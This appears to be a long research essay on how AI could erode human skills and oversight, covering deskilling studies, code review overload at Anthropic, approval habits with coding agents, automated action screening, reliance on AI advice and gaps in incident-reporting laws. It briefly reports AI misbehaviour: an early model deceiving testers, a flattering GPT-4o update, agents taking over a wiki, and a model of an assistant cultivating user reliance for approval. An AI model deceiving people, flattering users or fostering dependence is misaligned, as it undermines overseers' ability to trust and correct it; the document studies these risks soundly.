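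Quiz scores varied widely within the AI group. Four people had the assistant write all their code and averaged 39%. The four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code did worst, at 24%, and were also the slowest. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been the most curious programmers, who would have learned more anyway.

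Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, varied the design of the tool instead. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that acted as a tutor, or with no AI. The tutor gave hints and withheld the answers. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, the results were:

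| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| AI tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The tutor did not cause this harm, but it produced no gain on the test either, even though its users had more than doubled their output in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both AI groups were learning faster than the other students.

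AI can also affect whether people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials in which 1,222 people worked on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Those who had received AI help did worse once it stopped and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers.

These experiments are much better than the Polish study at identifying a cause, because they assigned AI at random. But they tested participants soon after the AI use, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such results don't by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. A programmer who learned little about Trio in half an hour could learn it properly the following week. The assistants were also old. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o in a chat window and expect the loss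 to be greater with tools that do the programming themselves, which leave the user less to do.

Failure to learn a skill is also harder to notice than the loss of one. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, observes that trained people's loss of skill shows up when compared with their earlier assessments. Novices who never learned the skill have no earlier result for comparison.

### Do the effects last?

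The longest record of people learning while AI was available covers competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The data don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as users solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users improved slightly less if their practice showed these traces more strongly. The difference was about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. The link was weaker and not statistically significant among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI pattern did, if anything, somewhat better.

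In Yao's interpretation, some people use AI to avoid practice while others use it to practise more, and contests without AI select the second group. This is plausible, but contestants may also have been more talented or determined to begin with. Even if the loss among ordinary users is real, 6% less progress is a much smaller loss than a generation being unable to program.

Yao also summarises studies with more encouraging results. In a three-month experiment, some patent lawyers worked with AI and others without it, then all did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either very well or very badly. When their AI assistant was down, call-centre workers still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. Chess players who trained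 with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, though players at world-champion level gained nothing.

The other studies that tracked people over time are inconclusive. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that people's accuracy on new problems, measured right after they used AI, fell over several weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could be the reason. Another study found neither lasting harm nor lasting benefit.

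The effect therefore seems to depend on whether a person still does the difficult part of the work. If so, AI need not erode people's skills, but it may still do so in practice, because an employer who buys AI to save time has little reason to let a trainee spend longer on a task to learn from it. Robotic surgery caused the same problem without generative AI. Yao recounts that an expert at the console could control the whole operation, so trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

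### When a profession loses its teachers

Open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change, depends largely on volunteers, and experienced volunteers train the new ones. Google Summer of Code pairs newcomers with mentors, and some newcomers later become mentors themselves. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues read the programme's mailing list for mentors from late 2022 to early 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

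Mentors used to judge newcomers by the code they submitted and teach them by commenting on it. Both are harder when AI writes the code. One mentor accepted an applicant with a sound proposal who turned out not to know basic programming tools. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Mentors spend more time checking work and enforcing rules about AI, and less time teaching. They described fatigue, and one organisation left the programme because it could no longer cope. When a mentor leaves, the future mentors they would have trained are lost too.

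This comes closest to showing that AI is driving teachers away, but it doesn't show that a profession is running out of teachers. Xing and colleagues did not test anyone's skill, interview the newcomers or count how many mentors had left. More than 1,000 organisations have taken part since 2005, so one withdrawal proves little. Some mentors also said AI saved them time on coordination and routine questions.

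A profession that stops training people can lose its teachers through retirement alone. Suppose that 1,000 experts work for 40 years each, with ages spread evenly, so that 25 retire each year. If training stops, 500 experts are left after 20 years and 125 after 35. Suppose also that training a successor takes five years of an expert's attention. After 35 years, none of the remaining experts has five years left before retirement, so it is already too late to train successors in the usual way. The public may not have noticed any problem, because the remaining experts can still do the job.

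In practice, the profession could ask retired experts to come back, shorten the course or learn from records. The United States had to do something similar in the 2000s, when it needed more Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Engineers spent years recovering the process, but their early batches still weren't right because the modern process removed an impurity that turned out to matter. The original material had contained this impurity, but the workers who made it hadn't known that it mattered, so they couldn't have written that down.

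Fogbank shows that a skill can depend on things even its experts can't explain. It also shows that a skill can be recovered after the people who could teach it are gone. The government still had old samples, capable chemists and plenty of money, and it knew the material could be made.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a whole society can lose skills if too few people learn from one another. In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short, but a few lucky or gifted learners match or surpass the original. From one generation to the next, the skill of the best person changes by about

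Δz = β(0.577 + ln N) − α

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. The formula includes ln N, the natural logarithm of N, because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner. A group needs about 616 learners to keep a skill from declining if α is seven times β, and about 1,674 if the skill becomes harder to copy and α rises to eight times β. A modest decline in how well people learn could therefore leave a small profession with too few members to maintain its skills, even if its membership stays the same.

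Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and mostly stopped eating fish. Henrich argued that their population was too small to maintain the more complex skills. Critics reply that Tasmanians may have given up bone tools and fish because other tools and food served them better, and that the environment often explains the complexity of people's tools better than population size does. They also question whether people learn the way the model assumes. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that societies lose skills they still need, and it comes from people without writing, who couldn't relearn a lost skill from written instructions.

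### Which lost skills would matter?

Societies often give up skills and rarely regret it. Few people today can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, for example. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the decline in doctors' ability to find polyps without AI as "skill reallocation". If a machine reliably finds the polyps, doctors can focus more on parts of the bowel that are hard to see, or on deciding which growths matter. On this view, the decline is no more worrying than an accountant being slow without a calculator.

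This reply is right about most skills. As Yao also recognises, a lost skill matters only if the machine fails or somebody has to judge its work. It is less clear that the reply applies to the Polish doctors. With the AI running, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If they had turned their attention to something more useful, this measure did not show it.

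Deskilling could contribute to a collapse even if it isn't permanent, because people may need a lost skill sooner than they can relearn it. If a translation service closed for good, people could learn languages again over several years, with some disruption in the meantime. But if a power grid failed or a hospital lost its computers, people would need the skills to respond within days.

The harm also depends on how many people need the skill at the same time. A hospital whose AI fails can borrow doctors from another, but if every hospital uses the same system and it fails everywhere, no hospital has doctors to spare. This is another form of the problem of shared blind spots.

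### Practice without the machine

The obvious remedy is to keep practising. *AI as Teammate* describes the loss of skill among trained people as the easiest training failure to undo, at least in principle, because they need only the practice that the machine displaced. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice for pilots, especially in navigation and in diagnosing faults.

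Practice works only if it resembles the emergency. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect this is because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not surprises. Armed forces have struggled with a similar problem for decades. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes that soldiers have to stay ready for tasks that some of them will never perform for real.

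Practising without AI can also harm patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If those figures hold, a hospital that switches the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients will find adenomas in about eight fewer people. The harm falls on current patients, while the benefit goes to people who may need a doctor during some future failure. Simulation avoids this trade-off but takes money and staff time, and a company that pays for it may lose business to one that doesn't.

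The remedy for novices is to make sure they still do the work that teaches them. The AI tutor in Turkey did this by withholding answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that when feedback encouraged people to reflect on their own thinking, they left less of it to an assistant. Some mentors in Google Summer of Code let newcomers use AI but ask them to explain and defend the result. The mentors then don't have to prove who wrote the code, which is nearly impossible, and the newcomers learn from the conversation.

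None of these measures is technically difficult. A hospital could adopt them now, and aviation already uses some of them. But each one uses up some of the time that AI was supposed to save, so organisations are most likely to adopt them where a regulator or insurer requires them.

### What would make the loss unrecoverable

Deskilling would be unrecoverable only if society still needed the skill and no one in any country could teach it. Records, simulators and old equipment would also have to be too poor to learn from, and rediscovery by trial and error would have to be impossible or too slow to help.

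AI would also have to be unable or unwilling to teach the skill. A machine that can do a job can often explain it, and the tutor in Turkey shows that AI can help people practise without harming what they learn. A society could not recover the skill if its AI systems stopped working after the human experts had gone, or if it could no longer trust what those systems taught. Both are possible, but each requires a second failure besides the loss of skill.

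No study so far comes close to showing all of this. The Polish study may have measured a lapse in attention, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. The experiments with programmers and students show that people can finish a task without learning from it, but not that they stay unable to learn. Xing and colleagues found tired mentors in one programme. There is even less evidence about medical trainees. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* warned that they might never develop sound clinical reasoning, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence from medical training.

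The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because few people are looking where it would appear. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the data that companies collect on AI use show far more about how people apply existing skills than about whether beginners are acquiring new ones. In the example of the 1,000 experts, such data could look normal for decades after the last trainee had qualified.

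## Is human oversight being given up piece by piece?

People may stop checking an AI's work even if they still know how to do the job themselves. Human oversight of an AI system means that people can see what it is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, and stop or change it if it isn't. They can lose this ability without anyone deciding to give it up. A company's AI may produce more than the staff have time to read, or the staff may get into the habit of approving whatever it produces. Competitors that check less may take the company's customers, and managers may relax a rule because nothing went wrong the last time they broke it.

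People can delegate a task without losing control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. A baker who lets a machine set the oven temperature still controls her bread if she tastes it and can change the setting. If she stops tasting it, she loses part of the loop, even though the oven's dial still works. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control through AI that is far less capable than a superintelligence and gains no control itself.

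### More code than people can read

Software engineers usually have a colleague read each change to a program before it goes into use. Figures from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, show how AI can overwhelm this check. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

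Suppose a reviewer in 2024 needed one hour to read what one engineer produced in a day. At the same reading speed, the reviewer would now need 45 hours. One hour of reading would cover about 2% of the code, and eight hours 18%.

The real gap may be smaller. Montoro points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't define a "contribution", and reviewers may not have read every line closely in 2024. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* put the typical engineer's output in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2024 level. Kwa (2026) warns that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, and that the calculation assumes new lines are as good and as concise as old ones. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter may partly reflect a different way of counting. Even an eightfold increase, however, turns an hour of review into a full working day.

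Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated check can catch errors that people don't. But the code in that test was written by humans. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so author and reviewer may share blind spots, which the test didn't measure.

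Anthropic is handing Claude more than coding. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude didn't work fully autonomously on any of it, so the 26% doesn't show how much of the work goes unchecked.

### Why rivals cut checks

When AI speeds up production but not review, companies that keep reviewing their work fall further behind those that stop. Suppose a new feature takes nine days to write and one day to review. Dropping the review would save 10% of the time. If AI makes the writing 45 times faster, the writing takes 0.2 days and the review still takes one, so a company that drops the review finishes in 0.2 days instead of 1.2, six times as fast as a rival that keeps it.

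In this example, the careless rival's customers don't notice any difference until a serious fault gets through. If serious faults are rare, the careful company may lose its market before the rival has an accident. If faults quickly cost the rival money, competition would favor the careful company instead, which is one reason competition doesn't always destroy safety. For example, banks lose business when they lose customers' money, and airlines lose business when their planes crash.

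Anthropic sees the same problem in its own industry. It thinks slowing AI development would probably be good for the world, but could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Competition also restricts what outsiders can check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This was real outside oversight because METR saw the evidence, but other researchers can't check how METR interpreted it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give several outside organisations access similar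 to that of its internal risk assessors.

### When approval becomes a habit

Even people who have time to check a machine's output may accept it without checking enough, a tendency called automation bias. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve about 93% of its requests for permission, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether they refuse the harmful ones.

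*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a test of human oversight that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the test, 1,053 paid developers used the agent, and partway through, each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command instead of an ordinary one. Only 13.6% refused, while Anthropic's automatic checker would have blocked 89% of the commands.

The developers may have been less careful in a paid study than they would be with their own files. Still, the gap is so large that a human adds little to the automatic checker. If their errors were independent, together they would catch about 90.5% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the checker alone. Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on most of its plans that month. Willison agrees that this is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, though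 he wants more independent evidence and notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through.

On these figures, users had mostly stopped overseeing individual commands before Anthropic changed the default. They were still asked for permission but rarely refused it. The new default probably makes dangerous commands less common, but it also gives users fewer chances to see what the agent is doing.

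*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, looked at how people used the agent when they still had to choose automatic approval themselves. It found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, although a typical stretch still lasted less than a minute.

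Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when they need to. This is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to supervise. But some of the rise in interruptions could come from the switch to automatic approval, because users who have approved everything in advance have to interrupt to stop a bad action, while those who approve each action can refuse it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also treats the rise as small. The study doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

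A fall in corrections is just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less for a year, and concludes that Claude's code works. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions, counting one as successful if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Better work would raise the success rate, but the rate might also rise if staff stopped looking for mistakes and the judge didn't find them itself.

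### How exceptions become the rule

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven astronauts. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines the decision to launch. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, concluded that the safety margin was still sufficient, and accepted the damage. Later flights came back with more damage, and the engineers gradually widened the range of damage they considered normal.

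The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. Their data did not meet NASA's usual standard of proof, and managers overruled them. Vaughan argues that the managers were following NASA's procedures, not knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. Years of small concessions had already made damaged rings acceptable under those procedures, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

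The safe return of all 24 earlier shuttle flights was weaker evidence for each concession than it seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would have been about a 62% chance of all 24 returning safely.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such changes tend to go in one direction. An organisation has three limits. It can run out of money, its staff can have too much work, or its way of working can become so unsafe that it has an accident. Managers try to avoid the first limit, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both efforts push the organisation towards the third. People feel the pressure of costs and workload every day, but they may not know where the safety limit is until they cross it.

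Redundant checks can hide a gradual loss of human oversight, because a person who stops checking sees no bad result as long as others still catch the errors. Each of the others can then stop checking too.

Vaughan and Rasmussen wrote about organisations run by people, but the process could easily apply to supervising AI. A team might cut its review time by 10% after every quarter without a serious fault. After five years with no such fault, it would spend only 12% as long on review as it did at the start, even though no one had proposed a cut that large.

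However, an organisation may also drop a precaution after a series of good results because it has learned that the precaution is unnecessary. Many precautions should be dropped, and researchers who study disasters rarely hear about the organisations that relaxed a rule and were right. One way to tell whether a change was justified is to look at the evidence for it. NASA relied mainly on analysis of past damage and on safe returns, but safe returns would have been likely even if the risk was high. Anthropic tested its automatic checker on dangerous commands before making it the default. That is better evidence, though it applies only to the kinds of commands tested.

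### Oversight that exists on paper

Many laws respond to these dangers by requiring a person to supervise the machine. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring oversight can therefore make things worse by legitimizing a system that nobody really checks.

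Suppose a welfare office buys software that recommends which claims to reject. When critics say the software makes too many mistakes, the office replies that an official makes every final decision. But the official has to decide 200 claims in an eight-hour day, less than two and a half minutes each, and nearly always accepts the recommendation. Without the official, the office might have had to show that the software was accurate enough to use. When a claim is wrongly rejected, the vendor can say it only offered advice, and the office can blame the official.

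European data protection law shows why the form of an oversight duty matters. It restricts important decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person. Regulators say that token involvement doesn't count, but a rejected claimant can't easily find out how long anyone looked at the file.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case. This puts the burden on the agency instead of the official overseeing the algorithm, though Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove human overseers.

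Even weak oversight has some value for the people whose cases get proper attention, because an official with the authority to say no will sometimes use it and a claimant has somebody to appeal to. But that doesn't justify telling everyone else that a person has checked their case. The experiment with Claude Code is consistent with Green's view of what people can do, since most of the developers failed to stop a danger that was visible on their screens.

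### Following advice without judging it

An assistant that only gives advice leaves the decision to its user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often conversations with Claude might weaken the user's judgement. They analysed 1.5 million conversations for the risk that users might come to believe something false, hand their moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values. In some cases, people repeatedly asked for messages to send to a romantic partner and seemed to send them word for word.

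Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100,000 such cases daily. Milder cases were more frequent, and the dangers were greater in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues could usually see only the conversation and not what the person believed or did afterwards, so their main figures measure the potential for disempowerment, not how many people lost control of their lives. They did find some evidence of actual harm, including people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written. Someone who relies on Claude for help but still acts on accurate beliefs and their own values isn't disempowered under their definition.

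The study also can't show whether the harms add up for any one person, because it examined single conversations. If everyone faced the same 1 in 1,000 risk per conversation, a person who had one conversation a day would have about a 31% chance of at least one severe case in a year. If the cases were concentrated among a few vulnerable people, those people would have many severe cases while most users would never have one.

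In a different sample, made up of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kinds of people who gave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more and discuss more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't establish that AI users in general are losing their judgement.

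Users also rated the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average. If this pattern holds generally, a company that watches only its ratings won't see the problem, and one that trains its AI to get better ratings could make it worse.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, has a simple model of how reliance can grow. Let r be the share of a person's decisions that follow the assistant's advice, g the rate at which using it builds reliance, and d the rate at which reliance fades. Then

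r(t+1) = (1 − d) r(t) + g (1 − r(t))

Suppose g is 0.05, d is 0.01, and the person starts with no reliance. After 10 rounds the person follows the advice 38% of the time, and after 30 rounds 70%. Reliance eventually settles at 83%. An inspector who measured reliance only on the first day would miss this growth. Oberman's example is a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, finds them usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

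Oberman also shows that an assistant rewarded for approval in each round can do better by building reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, building reliance helps the assistant in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. He describes the equation as a caricature and doesn't estimate its rates from real users. The equation also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, such as a driver who sees an odd detour and guesses that there is traffic ahead.

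### When people check less but keep control

Leaders of large organisations set rules, look at unusual cases and sample the rest. A hospital director, for example, doesn't approve each prescription. Moving people from checking every AI action to checking the exceptions can therefore improve oversight, particularly if they had stopped paying attention to each action.

Anthropic's AI agents take too many actions for people to check each one, so it has to rely on software for some of the screening. According to internal figures reported by KSL, about 30,000 agents were working on its main research platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screened each action before an agent carried it out, more than a billion in all, and blocked about one in 47,000. Spending five seconds on each of a billion actions would have taken nearly 8,700 people working full time for a month, while eleven people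 could have spent five minutes on each of the roughly 21,000 blocked actions in the same time.

This kind of oversight is only as good as the filter that picks the exceptions. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the filter misses most of what they try. To find out which, people have to examine some of the actions the filter allowed.

Machine-checked proof is a more complete substitute for reading code. An engineer writes down precisely what a program must do, such as never letting one user read another's files. A person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets this requirement. A small, well-tested program checks every step, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how easy it is to follow. People still need to read the requirement, but it can be far shorter than the code, so the 45 hours of review may shrink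 to a manageable amount.

Proving code correct has worked on real software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports over 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a computer. But in six years' worth of computing time, the tests never made the proved parts of one compiler, CompCert, produce wrong code. Such proofs used to take experts years to write. AI can now write many of them, which can help people trust AI-written code when there is too much of it to read.

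A proof shows only that a program meets the requirements somebody wrote down. A program that deletes everyone's files would satisfy a rule against reading other people's files. Nobody can state precisely what makes a welfare decision fair or a research programme wise, so for many of the choices people now delegate, there is no precise requirement that a system could be proved to meet.

People also still hold back systems that fail their tests. In 2025 the outside evaluator Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of its model Claude Opus 4, which had deceived people too often in tests. Anthropic trained it further and released a later version. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. These decisions matter more than approving any single line of code.

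They are also open to the pressures that Rasmussen described. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to its GPT-4o model behaved slightly oddly. The company released it anyway, partly because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI could still reverse the release, and it withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much.

### Which delegations can people still reverse?

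OpenAI could easily withdraw the GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version and users could switch to it at once. Turning off automatic approval in a programming agent is even easier. This brings back the requests for permission, but it doesn't make developers pay attention to them. The developers who approved a dangerous command were also being asked for permission.

It takes longer to recover an understanding of work that nobody has read. Suppose AI writes code each day that would take 45 hours to read, and a reviewer reads one hour's worth. After a year of 250 working days, the unread code would take 11,000 hours to read, or five and a half working years of eight-hour days, even if no new code arrived. In practice, engineers would delete some of it, rewrite the most important parts and have AI explain the rest, but the explanations would help only if engineers had good reason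 to trust them. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Reliance on advice can also continue after the decision to end it. In Oberman's model with the rates above, reliance takes 69 rounds without further encouragement to fall by half. The model assumes that people can still do as well alone as they could at the start, which may be untrue if reviewers have lost the skills they need.

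A single organisation can reverse most of these delegations if it accepts the drawbacks. A welfare office, for example, can return to human decisions as long as it has the staff, records and legal authority. Reversal gets harder once other institutions have adapted. If courts, banks and other offices expect an answer within seconds, an office that takes a week disrupts all of them. The dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could in this way make a reversible choice permanent in practice.

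AI developers face the most difficult version of this problem, because each fears that others will continue if it stops. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build its own successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge of development. This is evidence against the idea that companies are giving up oversight without noticing, but Anthropic sets the policy itself and can revise it.

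## Why do incident reports and harm thresholds miss this route?

Governments and researchers track harm from AI mainly by collecting reports of incidents, such as a crash or a data leak, and judging each one separately against a severity scale or a legal threshold. This method, known as per-incident classification, works well for accidents, which have a time, a place and a victim, but badly for a slow decline, because it leaves out most of the evidence before anyone adds it up.

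### Four steps from event to report

Suppose the AI that runs a country's power grid cuts off a district for an hour. An official classifying the outage first decides that it counts as an incident, because something harmful happened at a known time. Next, the official has to establish that the software caused it, rather than something like a fallen tree. The only damage is some spoiled food, so the outage scores 2 on a severity scale of 5. Companies have to report only incidents that score at least 4, so the company running the grid doesn't have to report this one.

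An official can reasonably decide that the harm from one evening is too small to record. But if the official makes the same decision about a thousand such evenings, the file will still be empty.

Each step leaves something out. Dropping a training drill or not replacing the night shift causes no event, so these decisions never enter the process, even though they are why nobody can restart the grid later. Harms with several causes often drop out when the official looks for a single cause. The severity score covers only the damage done that evening, so the thousandth outage scores 2 like the first, even if most of the engineers who could have repaired the grid have left. Finally, the threshold counts every score below 4 as zero, so even a thousand of these outages add up to zero.

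### California's "single incident"

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates the developers of the largest AI models. The law's text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

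Suppose 100 people each use a model's expert help to release a toxic chemical, and each release seriously injures 40 people. That makes 4,000 serious injuries, but no single release crosses the injury threshold. If each release also does $20 million of damage, the total is $2 billion, but no release comes close to the damage threshold. The law doesn't define "single incident", so officials could argue that a coordinated series of attacks was one incident. That argument would be much harder to make if 100 strangers had acted separately.

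The threshold of 50 doesn't apply to everything that developers must report. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any death or bodily injury that results from losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives them, even if nobody gets hurt.

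The main obstacle to counting slow harms is the kind of conduct required, more than the number of casualties. An incident counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful oversight. A chatbot that left a million people less able to think for themselves would do none of these things. The definition affects planning as well as reporting, because large developers have to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and may leave out anything that doesn't qualify.

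From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report with combined figures on the incidents it has reviewed, but these will cover only incidents serious enough to count individually. Another state department will consider each year whether to update three of the law's definitions, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower bar for casualties. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

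- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One badly injured person is enough to meet the definition, so each of the hundred chemical releases could qualify if the reporting duty covered the AI system involved. But the condition for infrastructure is poorly suited to harms that accumulate, because it requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible, and an hour's blackout is neither. In the grid scenario, engineers could reverse every disruption except the last, so none would meet the definition until it was too late to recover.

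Article 73 contains the Act's main reporting duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Sharing of information on serious incidents*, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten if somebody died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and public services.

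This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, lists incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to delay.

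Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has already filed one report, about a German wiki that its AI agents had taken over. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm in that case. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm, but has no obvious deadline for unintended model behaviour that causes no concrete harm.

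### Harms that never become incidents

Both laws start from an event. So do the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that is developing a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the OECD ties an "incident" to harm and uses "hazard" for harm that might still happen. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) finds no consensus on what an AI incident is, but also defines one as an event that caused or nearly caused harm.

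Some harms fit neither OECD term well. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe "standing conditions", such as the slow erosion of reliable information. These are ongoing, low-severity harms across a large population, with no clear start, end or single incident. They are already happening, so they are more than hazards, but there is no event to report.

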